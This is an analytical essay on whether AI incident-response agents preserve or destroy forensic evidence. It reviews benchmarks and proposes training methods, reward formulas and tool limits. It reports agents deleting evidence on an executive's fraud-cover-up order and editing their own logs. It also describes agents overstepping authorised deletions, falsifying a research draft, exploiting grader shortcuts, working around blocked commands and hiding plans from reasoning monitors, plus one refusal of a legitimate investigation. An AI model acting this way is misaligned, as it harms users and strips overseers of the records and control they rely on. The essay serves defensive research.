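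In tests on logs from 25 incidents and five false alarms, the system's average recovery time was 13.5, against 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models. An action that includes unnecessary steps counts as two, so a plan that saved more evidence than the reference answer could look slower if the grader judged the extra steps unnecessary. Hammar and colleagues recommend that a person check the suggested actions in most cases, which would catch some of these problems if the person knows what to look for.

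### Two sequences with the same score

Suppose an intruder has installed malware on a server and created an account there. Some of the malware's code exists only in memory. Two agents respond:

| Step | Agent A | Flag | Agent B | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolates the server | Containment | Isolates the server | Containment |
| 2 | Searches for other affected machines | Assessment | Searches for other affected machines | Assessment |
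| 3 | Copies the memory and the disk | Preservation | Kills the malware, deletes its files and the account | Eviction |
| 4 | Kills the malware, deletes its files and the account | Eviction | Copies the disk | Preservation |
| 5 | Fixes the flaw the intruder used | Hardening | Fixes the flaw the intruder used | Hardening |
| 6 | Restarts the service | Restoration | Restarts the service | Restoration |

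Both agents finish in six actions with all six flags at 1, so the planner's criteria favor neither. But Agent B has lost the code that was in memory, and its copy of the disk contains at best fragments of the deleted files.

The definition of the preservation flag doesn't say how much of the evidence has to survive. A strict judge would leave Agent B's flag at 0, but copying a disk normally sets it. Because the flag is yes-or-no, it also doesn't show whether an agent saved a complete memory image or one log file.

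Counting actions also favours large, destructive ones, because one action can set several flags. Rebuilding a server from a clean, patched image could achieve eviction, hardening and restoration together. An agent that isolates the server, assesses the damage, rebuilds the server and then saves the firewall's logs needs four actions, two fewer than Agent A, which has far better evidence. Copying the disk and memory before the rebuild, instead of saving the logs after it, would also take four actions, but the count gives the agent no reason to choose that version.

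### What the 2026 successors change

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, February 2026) keeps the six flags but adds a target order to the prompt, which describes an ideal response that preserves evidence third and removes the attacker fourth. Its example of good preservation is also much better than the 2025 one. In it, full disk and memory images of a database server are saved in write-protected storage, along with the relevant logs.

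The order is only advice to the model, however. Under the prompt for updating the flags, a flag can change from false to true but never back. If an agent saves a disk image on the compromised server and later wipes that server, the preservation flag stays true even though the evidence is gone.

The model's predictions matched the dataset on all six flags in 98% of test cases. For the preservation flag, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.997 out of 1. But the test cases came from the same mostly synthetic dataset as the training examples. The scores therefore measure how well the model predicts the dataset's labels for what an action should achieve, which is easier than checking whether a real disk image is complete.

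The system also plans slowly, taking an average of 20 minutes to produce a plan of five actions on one high-end graphics processor. Preservation is the third action, so if each action takes equally long to plan, about 12 minutes will pass before the agent starts to preserve anything. Many of the open connections will have closed by then. A prewritten collection script would avoid this delay.

A second successor, *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, August 2026), gives each server its own six flags. It also tries out actions in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the affected network, and rules out any that fail to run there. In tests on a network of five servers, the system recovered from about 90% of incidents, while the leading general-purpose models recovered from fewer than 75%.

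A digital twin could do a lot to protect evidence, because an agent can investigate and make mistakes in the copy without disturbing the original. In a cloud environment, Gao and colleagues suggest building the twin from snapshots of the affected machines. If somebody keeps an untouched set of those snapshots, the disk contents are preserved before cleanup begins. But the twin tests only whether an action works, so a command that erases a log can pass the test.

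The August system also ranks actions by how long they take to run, which is more realistic than counting them but favors saving less evidence. Copying 64 GB of memory and copying one log file each count as one action, but the log file takes much less time to copy and may be enough to set the flag. The language model still estimates the flags, so no independent check prevents the planner from saving only the evidence that is quickest to collect.

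### STAIR enforces an order but does not score it

*STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making preservation a requirement. Its system, released in August, uses the same six stages in a fixed order. A language model assesses which stages are complete, and a router sends the agent to the first one that isn't. Each stage has its own tools, and the cleanup tools belong to the eviction stage, so the agent normally can't delete malware until the model has judged that the evidence is preserved. If new evidence turns up later, the router can send the agent back to preserve it.

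This is a much stronger safeguard than a sentence in a prompt, although it still depends on a language model's judgement. STAIR also keeps a running map of the affected machines, files and actions, so it is less likely to lose track of a log on another server during a long response.

Jiang and colleagues built 44 test cases in which an attack has already compromised a small network of real software. They used 30 to develop STAIR and held back 14 for testing, with ten runs of each. STAIR's overall defence score was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for Claude Code running the same model and 0.54 for an adapted version of the 2025 planner. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adapted planner, which couldn't revise its plan after seeing what its actions did.

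The score is a weighted average:

score = 0.40 × recovery + 0.30 × attack suppression + 0.15 × successful execution + 0.15 × service continuity

Recovery measures whether the agent repaired and restored the system. Attack suppression measures whether it stopped the attacker from achieving anything further. Successful execution is the share of the agent's actions that ran properly, and service continuity measures whether legitimate services stayed up.

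None of the four terms in the score measures whether the agent preserves evidence. An agent could destroy every log on a server and still score 1.0, unless one of the hidden checks for that case involved a lost file. This omission is strange because Jiang and colleagues warn that isolating machines, killing processes and deleting files can destroy forensic evidence as well as disrupt services, and the score does include a term for service disruption.

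Their own records suggest the omission matters. In one case, malware on an infected machine attacked a mail server, leaving evidence on both. When the researchers removed STAIR's map and its database of past responses, the agent kept treating the mail server's logs as unconfirmed and never preserved them. It also began cleaning up the infected machine before it finished preserving evidence there. When they removed the fixed stages as well, the agent deleted files before it tried to preserve them.

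These are selected runs of a single incident, so they don't show how often this happens. The average score fell from 0.95 for the full system to 0.69 without the map and database, and to 0.60 without the stages, mainly because those versions were worse at repairing systems and stopping attacks. A version that recovered every system but lost all the evidence would still have scored very well.

Another run shows why an agent needs the evidence for its own work. Claude Code deleted a file that the attack had created but left open the file-transfer route that the attacker had used to put it there. When the researchers repeated the attack, the file came back. This is a small example of CISA's whack-a-mole problem. An agent loses points for this failure, so the scoring rewards it for using evidence, though not for keeping it.

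### SecRespond asks for quarantine

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised hosts. Each model received a copy of a host's disk, plus alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to explain the break-in and write a plan for fixing it. No model found and fixed everything on any host. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%.

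The disk copy was read-only and nobody carried out the plans, so the models could only recommend destroying evidence during the test. They had instructions to preserve evidence and to "recommend backup/quarantine over deletion".

The scoring gives this instruction little weight. Wang and colleagues divide the task into 280 checkpoints, grouped under 52 capabilities, such as finding a malicious process or removing a hidden account. Preserving evidence is not one of the 52 capabilities. The paper also lists removing a malicious file as an example of a correct first step, although the instructions asked for quarantine. An individual checkpoint could still reward quarantine, but a model that ignored the instruction throughout would probably lose few points.

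One rule does allow a penalty. If a plan recommends something that could cause data loss or disrupt a service and doesn't mention the risk, the grader sets the planning score for that checkpoint to zero. A strict grader could apply this to a plan that wipes a disk without copying it. But the model can avoid the penalty by adding a warning, even if the plan still wipes the disk without copying it.

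For the two Windows hosts, the prompt also told the models that another agent would carry out the plan on a live server. The models had to label each step with the kind of risk it involved and say whether it needed a person's approval. The labels include risks to accounts, networks, services and data. This is a sensible format for a responder agent, and it would be easy to add a label for steps that destroy evidence.

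In SecRespond, agents also missed a lot of evidence. Between 60% and 70% of the attackers' actions produced no alert and left only traces on the disk. On average, the models scored 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and addresses, but 58.8% for detecting the methods attackers had used to stay on the machine. On one server, the attacker guessed a password by brute force and then cleared the login log. Most models worked out how the attacker got in, but they scored close to zero for recovering evidence of the guessing.

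An agent therefore shouldn't save only the files it finds suspicious. If it misses a hidden startup script and then rebuilds the server, the script is gone and nobody will know it existed. A snapshot of the whole disk preserves the evidence the agent overlooked.

Some of the poor planning comes from not following a procedure. Wang and colleagues gave the models a written routine based on the work of a professional response team, without any answers to the test. GPT-5.4's planning score on one host rose from 26% to 83%. But the routine could also narrow a model's attention, and GLM-5.1's detection score on another host fell by 12 percentage points. Separately, Claude Opus 4.7 refused on every attempt to investigate a host infected through a malicious software package, much as hosted models had refused to help Hugging Face with its logs.

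### AIR and the CAGE challenges

AIR, a system from February 2026, applies incident response to an agent's own mistakes. It detects when an agent has done something harmful, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Its three main measures are success at detection, remediation and eradication. Destroying evidence doesn't directly lower any of them, although an agent that loses track of what it did may write a worse rule. This gap is serious because the agent repairing the damage may be the one that caused it.

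The CAGE challenges are a series of simulated networks in which researchers test automated defenders. In the second challenge, the defender loses up to one point per turn for each machine on which the attacker has administrator access, and ten points when the attacker disrupts a critical server. It also loses one point each time it restores a machine to a clean state, because this interrupts the machine's users.

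The reward has no term for evidence. Restoring a server that the attacker controls carries a one-point penalty but prevents a one-point loss per turn, so it increases the total reward if it keeps the attacker out for more than one turn. The penalty discourages needless wiping, but it is the same whether or not the defender investigated the machine first.

The fourth challenge uses a larger network with simulated employees. The defender loses points when employees can't do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Jiang and colleagues also tested STAIR on this challenge, where it averaged −4,313 points over 50 games, compared with −6,061 for Claude Code and −6,798 for no defence. STAIR was clearly the better defender, but preserving evidence again doesn't affect the score, so it would have done just as well if it had erased every trace of the attacker.

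These designers understandably left evidence out. A simulator can easily count the machines an attacker controls, while the value of a memory image depends on a later investigation that may never happen. But training an agent on a reward that omits evidence teaches it that destroying evidence carries no penalty. Changing the objective would be part of the remedy.

### Deleting evidence on an executive's orders

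General-purpose agents can destroy evidence for different reasons, which call for different remedies. An agent that receives an improper order should refuse it. Recoverable deletion limits the damage from a careless agent. If an agent might hide its own conduct, its logs should be stored where it can't change them.

Rivasseau (April 2026) simulated a company in which an executive told an agent to delete messages that showed fraud and violence. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models, and the agents complied in 105 of the 160 runs (66%).

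The average hides a sharp division between models. Four never complied, and the other 12 made all 105 deletions across their 120 runs, a compliance rate of about 88%. This suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that an agent can be made useful without this kind of obedience.

Ten runs are too few to show that a model would never comply. A model that complied a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of not complying in any of the ten runs (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Repeating one scenario also provides little evidence about others. A model might recognise an obvious cover-up of violence but still delete a few awkward accounting records.

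The prompt pushed the models strongly towards obedience, so 66% is not an estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary offices. The result is still worrying, because a dishonest manager could write an equally forceful prompt. Newer models have replaced the ones Rivasseau tested and could be better or worse. Anyone choosing a model to work with company records should run a similar test on the current version, with both blatant and ambiguous orders.

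Companies that deploy responder agents should take this result seriously even if they trust their managers, because an intruder who takes over a manager's account can give the same order. The agent would then destroy evidence for the attacker while treating the order as legitimate. In real life, the person giving such an order could also be committing a crime.

### Deleting data by accident

In April 2026, a coding agent carelessly deleted PocketOS's production database. Nobody had told it to, and there is no sign that it was trying to hide anything. According to the title of Crane's account, the agent later "confessed in writing".

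The case mainly involved lost business data rather than evidence, but an agent that deletes a production database without checking its contents could delete an audit log the same way.

The delay that Railway later added to such deletions would have helped in the PocketOS case. Training the agent to refuse improper orders would not have helped, because it received none. Training it to be honest would not have helped either, since it admitted the deletion when asked.

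Agents can also fail to report a deletion because they haven't noticed it, as often happened in the cases Zhong and colleagues studied. The trace may show that an agent never looked at the result of its command, even though its upbeat summary could easily make a reader suspect a cover-up.

### Hiding its own conduct

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also looked for concealment and found no attempt at it in any of the four incidents.

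This is encouraging but limited evidence. If models tried to hide their conduct in a quarter of such incidents, there would still be about a 32% chance of seeing no concealment in four incidents. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and the four cases don't include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

The models also had little reason to hide anything, since an agent that thinks it is attacking a practice target, as instructed, has no misconduct to conceal. A better test would use an agent that realises it has just broken a real system and can still access the logs. Anthropic's finding is therefore better evidence of recklessness than of how the models would behave after discovering a serious mistake.

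Some current agents can identify the records of their own behaviour and try to change them. METR found agents researching how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July altered some of the logs they could reach. Those agents were working on hacking tasks, where covering one's tracks is a normal technique, so they may be more inclined to conceal things than an agent that maintains a company's servers.

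It can be hard to tell concealment from tidying because the command may be identical. If an agent deletes a script that damaged a database, an investigator should check whether it also deletes its scripts after jobs that go well. If it does, the deletion was probably routine, but if it deletes them only after failures, concealment is much more likely. The agent's report to the user also matters. An agent that deletes the script but describes the damage in full has lost some evidence, while one that deletes it and says the job went smoothly has also misled the person who could have investigated.

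## Training agents to prefer quarantine

Nobody appears to have published work on training an AI agent specifically to quarantine things instead of deleting them. OpenAI has come closest by training its coding models to leave users' changes alone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for destructive behaviour. Training for quarantine is still a proposal, but developers could do it with techniques they already use.

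### Developers' rules on irreversible actions

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model works on its own. Anthropic says that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. It also accepts that waiting for people can waste a lot of time, and suggests making choices clear and reversible so that work can continue. Quarantine fits this advice well, because an agent that has moved a suspicious file to a locked store can keep working, and a person can decide later what to do with the file.

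OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects as a way to limit the damage when a model understands a task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. It also tells models to be especially careful about irreversible side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in unspecified details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

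These rules cover irreversible actions in general, and an agent could try to follow them and still destroy evidence. If a user asks it to remove malware, the user has authorised a deletion, so the agent may not regard the loss of the only copy as a side effect. The agent needs to know that it can remove malware from a server without destroying the malware.

### OpenAI's training against destructive actions

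OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a job. To reduce this, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the model to resolve such conflicts with the user before continuing.

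The results, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) brings together, are mixed:

| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Perfectly reverting its own changes | Preserving the user's work while reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first column shows a clear improvement after the new training, although *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, points out that 88% is still 12 points short of a perfect score. The other two columns come from a harder test in which, after a long session, the agent has to undo its own changes without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on this test than its predecessor, even though OpenAI had just trained it not to revert users' edits.

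The harder test matters for quarantine because it is a kind of cleanup. A model that had learned to protect files while writing code did not protect them while tidying up afterwards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), scores rose with the next model, which was trained on the cleanup task itself. The models differed in other ways too, so the training may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a developer who wants an agent to preserve evidence during incident response should probably train it on incident response.

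An agent can also avoid destroying anything by failing to do its job. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore adds a score for completing a difficult task correctly without overwriting data that the agent should have left alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's largest model, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites but 0.44 for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.44, respectively. OpenAI relied partly on extra prompting to make earlier models cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be cautious without it.

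In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. Asking the user first would have been best, but a habit of taking snapshots before deleting anything would have made the mistake recoverable.

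### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic ran two tests of destructive behaviour on Claude Mythos Preview, one in a synthetic environment and one based on transcripts from Claude Code. In the transcript test, the models continued from the same point in sessions that Anthropic chose because they contained destructive actions. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Code*, a page from an outside summary of Anthropic's findings.

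*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of that summary, reports that internal patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during the model's reckless episodes, even when its written reasoning left it unclear whether it knew what it was doing. Patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed reduced the model's deliberation and made it more destructive, while patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. If these results hold more widely, training an agent to stop and think before it deletes something could prevent much of the destructive behavior.

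A model can become more cautious without becoming less useful. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer legitimate requests. But the later Mythos 5 still sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic found signs inside the model that it is aware of overstepping at the time.

Neither company appears to have published a score for how much evidence its models preserve. A model that never deletes a user's work could do very well on all these tests and still wipe an intruder's malware without keeping a copy.

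### Written rules

The easiest proposal to implement is to put the preference in the agent's instructions. A rule for a responder agent might read: "Move suspicious files to the evidence store. Do not destroy the only copy of anything that may explain the incident unless an authorised person approves."

There is some evidence that such rules work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to confuse. Some tests included a confirmation policy, which is a written list of when to stop and get the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of tests without the policy and 0.0% with it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had a rate of 0.0% in both cases. On this measure, written instructions improved the older model as much as new training did. However, OpenAI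 had already trained the older model to follow such policies, so the instructions alone may do less for other models.

A written rule can also fail because the agent reads it too narrowly. OpenAI found that misbehaviour in coding tasks often came from models assuming that an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. An agent with that habit might obey a rule against deleting logs but overwrite them with blank lines. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 suggests that a model can also recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway. Agents may therefore need training to follow a rule reliably.

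### Demonstrations

Developers could also train the agent on examples of good responses. In each one, an experienced responder would isolate a machine, copy its memory, freeze the malware, move it to a locked store, check that the copy opens, and report what remains. The model would learn to predict each of the responder's steps from everything before it. OpenAI did something similar when it taught GPT-6 Astra to apply its general rules, the Model Spec, by working through a large and varied set of examples.

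The training examples should include failures. If every copy succeeds, the agent may never learn to check whether a copy worked. A good demonstration would show a memory copy failing because the disk is full, and the responder redirecting it to other storage instead of continuing with the cleanup. Other examples should show a responder correctly deleting files, or the agent may learn to archive every file.

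Real examples are hard to get because companies rarely share detailed records of their incidents. Language models could write synthetic examples, but these would probably repeat the models' mistakes. Experienced investigators should check at least the examples in which the order of the steps matters, since a plan that copies the memory after killing the malware can look competent to anyone else.

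### Comparing a wipe with a quarantine

Reviewers can often judge which of two responses is better even if they couldn't write a good one themselves. A developer could show them pairs of responses to the same incident and train the agent towards the ones they prefer. In a common version of this method, a reward model gives each response a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to match the reviewers' choices using this formula:

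P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the reward model scores a quarantine 3 and a wipe 1, it predicts that a reviewer would choose the quarantine about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the agent to produce responses that score highly.

In a good preference pair, two agents remove the same malware, restore the same service and write similar reports, and differ only in whether they preserve the evidence. If the quarantine responses are always longer, or always contain the word "forensic", the reward model may learn to favour length or vocabulary instead. Reviewers should see the state of the machine afterwards as well as the report, because an agent can describe a quarantine that it never carried out.

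Some pairs should favour deletion:

| Situation | Delete or kill straight away | Preserve first | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on an isolated server | Delete the file | Copy the memory, then lock the file away | Preserve |
| Scratch files after a job that went well | Delete them | Put them in the evidence store | Delete |
| Ransomware encrypting files on a physical machine, and a freeze has failed | Kill the process | Copy the memory while it runs | Kill |
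| A script that has just damaged a database | Delete the script | Save it with the agent trace | Preserve |

The agent may run almost the same command in the second and fourth rows, since in both it deletes a script it wrote for itself. It can get both right only if it considers what happened during the job. Training on pairs like these would teach it more than a list of file types to keep.

### A test with a separate investigator

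Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and planners that track recovery with yes-or-no flags show how little a simple preservation flag measures. A better test would ask whether somebody else can work out what happened from what the agent left behind. It could work like this:

1. The developer builds a small virtual network and runs a scripted attack on it. The script keeps a hidden list of 20 events, such as the first login, the theft of a key and the installation of a backdoor.
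2. The test system copies every machine's disk and memory just before the agent starts.
3. The agent receives an alert and cleans up.
4. A separate program checks that the attack has stopped, the malware can't run and the service works.
5. An investigator, which could be a person or another model, receives whatever survived and writes a timeline. Each event in the timeline must cite an original record.
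6. The test system compares the timeline with the hidden list.
7. The investigator also tries to reconstruct the events from the copies taken in step 2, in a separate session.

The last step keeps the agent from losing points for the investigator's limitations. If the investigator can find only 16 of the 20 events on the untouched machines, the agent could only have destroyed the evidence of those 16. If the investigator finds 12 of them after the cleanup, the agent destroyed the evidence of 4 out of 16, or 25%.

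The test would take a lot of resources because reinforcement learning may need thousands of attempts, each with a fresh network and at least one investigation. A developer could use a simpler automatic check on most attempts and run the full investigation on a random sample, provided the agent can't tell which attempts are in the sample.

### A score for speed and evidence

The developer has to combine the speed of the cleanup and the evidence lost into one number. A simple version, offered here only as an illustration, is:

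score = −*m* − *w* × *L*

Here *m* is the number of minutes the agent took, *L* is the share of events that the investigator can no longer reconstruct, and *w* is how many minutes of delay it would be worth accepting to avoid losing all the evidence. Suppose wiping a server takes 5 minutes and loses 70% of the events, while quarantining it takes 9 minutes and loses 5%. The scores are then:

- wipe: −5 − 0.70*w*
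- quarantine: −9 − 0.05*w*

Quarantine is the better choice when −9 − 0.05*w* is greater than −5 − 0.70*w*. This simplifies to 0.65*w* > 4, so *w* must exceed about 6.2.

| *w* | Wipe | Quarantine | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8.5 | −9.25 | Wipe |
| 10 | −12 | −9.5 | Quarantine |
| 60 | −47 | −12 | Quarantine |

An organisation that would accept even seven minutes of delay to save all the evidence should therefore prefer quarantine in this example. But the developer should vary *w* with the incident. With the earlier dollar figures for the cost of delay, *w* would be about 100 for an isolated server and 0.4 while ransomware is encrypting shared files. An agent trained with *w* fixed at 60 would learn to collect evidence equally slowly in both situations. The developer should also give the agent the facts it needs to tell them apart.

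The formula would also give a perfect score of 0 to an agent that does nothing, because that agent takes no time and destroys nothing. Any attempt that fails the check in step 4 should therefore score lower than the worst possible success. If the time limit is 60 minutes and *w* is 60, a failure should score below −120.

### Penalties for irreversible side effects

Researchers have also proposed general penalties for side effects, which wouldn't require anyone to script attacks or list events. Two of the best known are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

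Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) introduced the first in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing at that step:

penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0)

The sum covers *N* possible states of the world. *R*₀(*s*) is how easily the agent could have reached state *s* after doing nothing, and *R*(*s*) is how easily it can reach *s* after its action, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

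Suppose a file can be in one of three states: in its original place, locked in quarantine, or permanently deleted. Before the agent acts, it can bring about any of them. It still can after quarantining the file, because it can put the file back, so the penalty is 0. (This ignores the extra step needed to restore the file, which would add a small penalty.) After permanently deleting the file, the agent can no longer bring about two of the three states, so the penalty is 2/3.

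So relative reachability favours quarantine without a specific reward for preserving evidence. But the penalty for deleting an empty scratch file is also 2/3, because that file can be in the same three states. The agent would have as much reason to save every temporary file as to save the malware. It might also be penalised for fixing the vulnerability the intruder used, since a good repair makes the "compromised" state harder to reach.

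Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed the other penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It looks at how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals, and penalises actions that change this:

penalty = (1/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could expect to do at goal *i* from then on. In simple grid worlds, the researchers found that even randomly chosen auxiliary goals could discourage an agent from causing side effects.

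This penalty could separate evidence from clutter if one of the goals were to find out how the intruder got in. Suppose a wipe reduced the agent's expected success at that goal from 0.9 to 0.2 and left two other goals unaffected. Averaged over the three goals, the penalty would be 0.7/3, or about 0.23, while deleting a scratch file would incur almost none. If the goals are random, however, there is no reason to expect the penalty to track what an investigator needs.

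Even with the right goal, the formula can penalise an agent for preserving evidence. It counts gains as well as losses, so saving memory that would otherwise have vanished raises the penalty, because the copy leaves the agent better able to investigate than if it had done nothing. The formula also measures the agent's own ability to investigate, although the evidence is for somebody else. Moving a disk image to storage that the agent can no longer read is often good practice, but it reduces that ability and so raises the penalty.

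The developer can solve both problems by counting only losses and measuring the investigator's ability instead of the agent's, which makes the penalty nearly the same as the reconstruction test. Adding a general side-effect penalty could still help, because it might discourage damage that the scripted incidents don't cover, but someone has to specify what counts as evidence.

### How the training could go wrong

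An agent trained to avoid losing evidence could start hoarding data. The score above penalizes saving a file only for the time it takes, so the agent might copy every mailbox on the server in case one email matters. The company would then have a large store of private data and passwords to protect. The developer should add a penalty for storage, and a much larger one for storing personal data unrelated to the incident. Some training tasks should also contain no incident, so that the best response is to delete the leftovers and finish.

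Agents can also fail by asking for approval at every step. OpenAI already tests for cases where a model asks for confirmation to avoid a task, even though the task is clear and no rule requires approval. In incident training, time should keep passing while the agent waits for an answer, because otherwise the agent loses nothing by asking. An agent that prefers quarantine should ask fewer questions, since it can usually quarantine a file without permission and ask only before destroying it.

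Slow containment is more dangerous. An agent that takes nine minutes loses the same number of points whether it isolates the server in the first minute and then copies the evidence, or copies first and isolates the server at the end, though the second order leaves the intruder free for most of that time. The developer could deduct five times as many points for each minute before containment. The first agent would then lose 5 + 8 = 13 points and the second would lose 45. Where the simulation can measure harm directly, for example by counting encrypted files, it would be better to base the penalty on that.

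Finally, the agent might learn to satisfy the grader without saving anything. If the reward depends only on an archive with a matching hash, an empty archive would earn it, because even an empty file has a valid hash. The investigator would notice the empty archive, but the agent could instead wipe the server and forge a convincing log. Each event must therefore cite an original record, which the test system can compare with its hidden copy. The agent could also plant a note telling an AI investigator that the evidence is complete, so the developer should use several different investigators and keep one out of training for the final test.

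Current models sometimes take this kind of shortcut. In another case from its internal monitoring, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol updating a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. The script had been given the expected answer. An agent that falsifies a research draft might also falsify an evidence report.

A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test, which OpenAI treats as a limitation of its own results. OpenAI penalised cheating across many training tasks, then planted tempting shortcuts in very hard hacking problems that it had not specifically trained for. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcuts in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. This suggests that good habits can carry over to unfamiliar tasks, which GPT-5.3-Codex's scores had given reason to doubt. But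 OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't show Astra would respect every limit in real use. A useful test of evidence preservation would use ordinary maintenance jobs, where nothing suggests that anybody is grading how the agent treats logs.

### Grading what the agent writes

Penalising an agent for writing "I'll delete this log so nobody notices" can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised an OpenAI model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model eventually learned to hide the plan and kept cheating.

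The same penalty would be especially harmful here because the agent's reasoning is part of the evidence. An agent that learned not to write about deleting logs might delete just as many, and investigators would lose the record that could have shown why. Rewarding reassuring phrases such as "I have preserved all relevant evidence" has a similar problem, because the agent can write them without preserving anything.

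The reward should depend on what is on the disk and in the evidence store. People can read the agent's reasoning to look for problems, as long as they don't directly penalize the text for what they find. But a developer can reasonably check the agent's final report against what happened, because the user relies on it. An agent that admits to destroying a log should still lose the points for the log, but it should score better than one that destroyed the same log and kept quiet. An extra penalty for admitting the loss would teach agents to conceal it.

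### Limiting the tools instead

There is a good case for controlling what the agent can delete instead of training it to prefer quarantine. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports a handful of cases in which the model wiped a user's home directory after incorrectly changing a setting that tells programs where that directory is. The users had given it full access with no sandbox, the barrier that normally confines an agent to certain files. OpenAI called the error "an honest mistake". A preference for quarantine would not have prevented the loss, because the model didn't intend to delete those files, but a sandbox or a recoverable delete would have.

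Tool limits also keep working when the model changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, so a company that relied on the model's trained behavior could have lost some protection through a routine upgrade. Tool limits also work against an intruder who has taken over a manager's account, and a company can test them in an afternoon without access to the model's training.

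The reply is that a responder agent can't clean up after an intruder without dangerous powers, such as the ability to kill processes, disable accounts or rebuild servers, and a tool that allows these actions can't easily detect when they would destroy evidence. For example, a tool could require a disk snapshot before every rebuild, but it couldn't determine whether the important code was only in memory or whether there was time to copy that memory. The agent may have to make those judgements itself when no person is available, such as at three in the morning.

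How well a limit works also depends on how the agent reacts to it. OpenAI tested what models do after a second model blocks a command as unsafe. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by trying something similar. When the software itself gave a warning or an access error, it looked for a way around in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never tried to bypass the blocked command, but it still worked around the warnings in 19% of runs. A responder agent with administrator access would have many more ways around a limit than these models had.

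Companies should still start with the limits, because they are available now and training for quarantine isn't. If developers train for quarantine, they should keep these limits in place during training and penalise attempts to get around them. Otherwise, an agent rewarded only for finishing quickly could learn to avoid using a locked evidence store because that is the fastest option.
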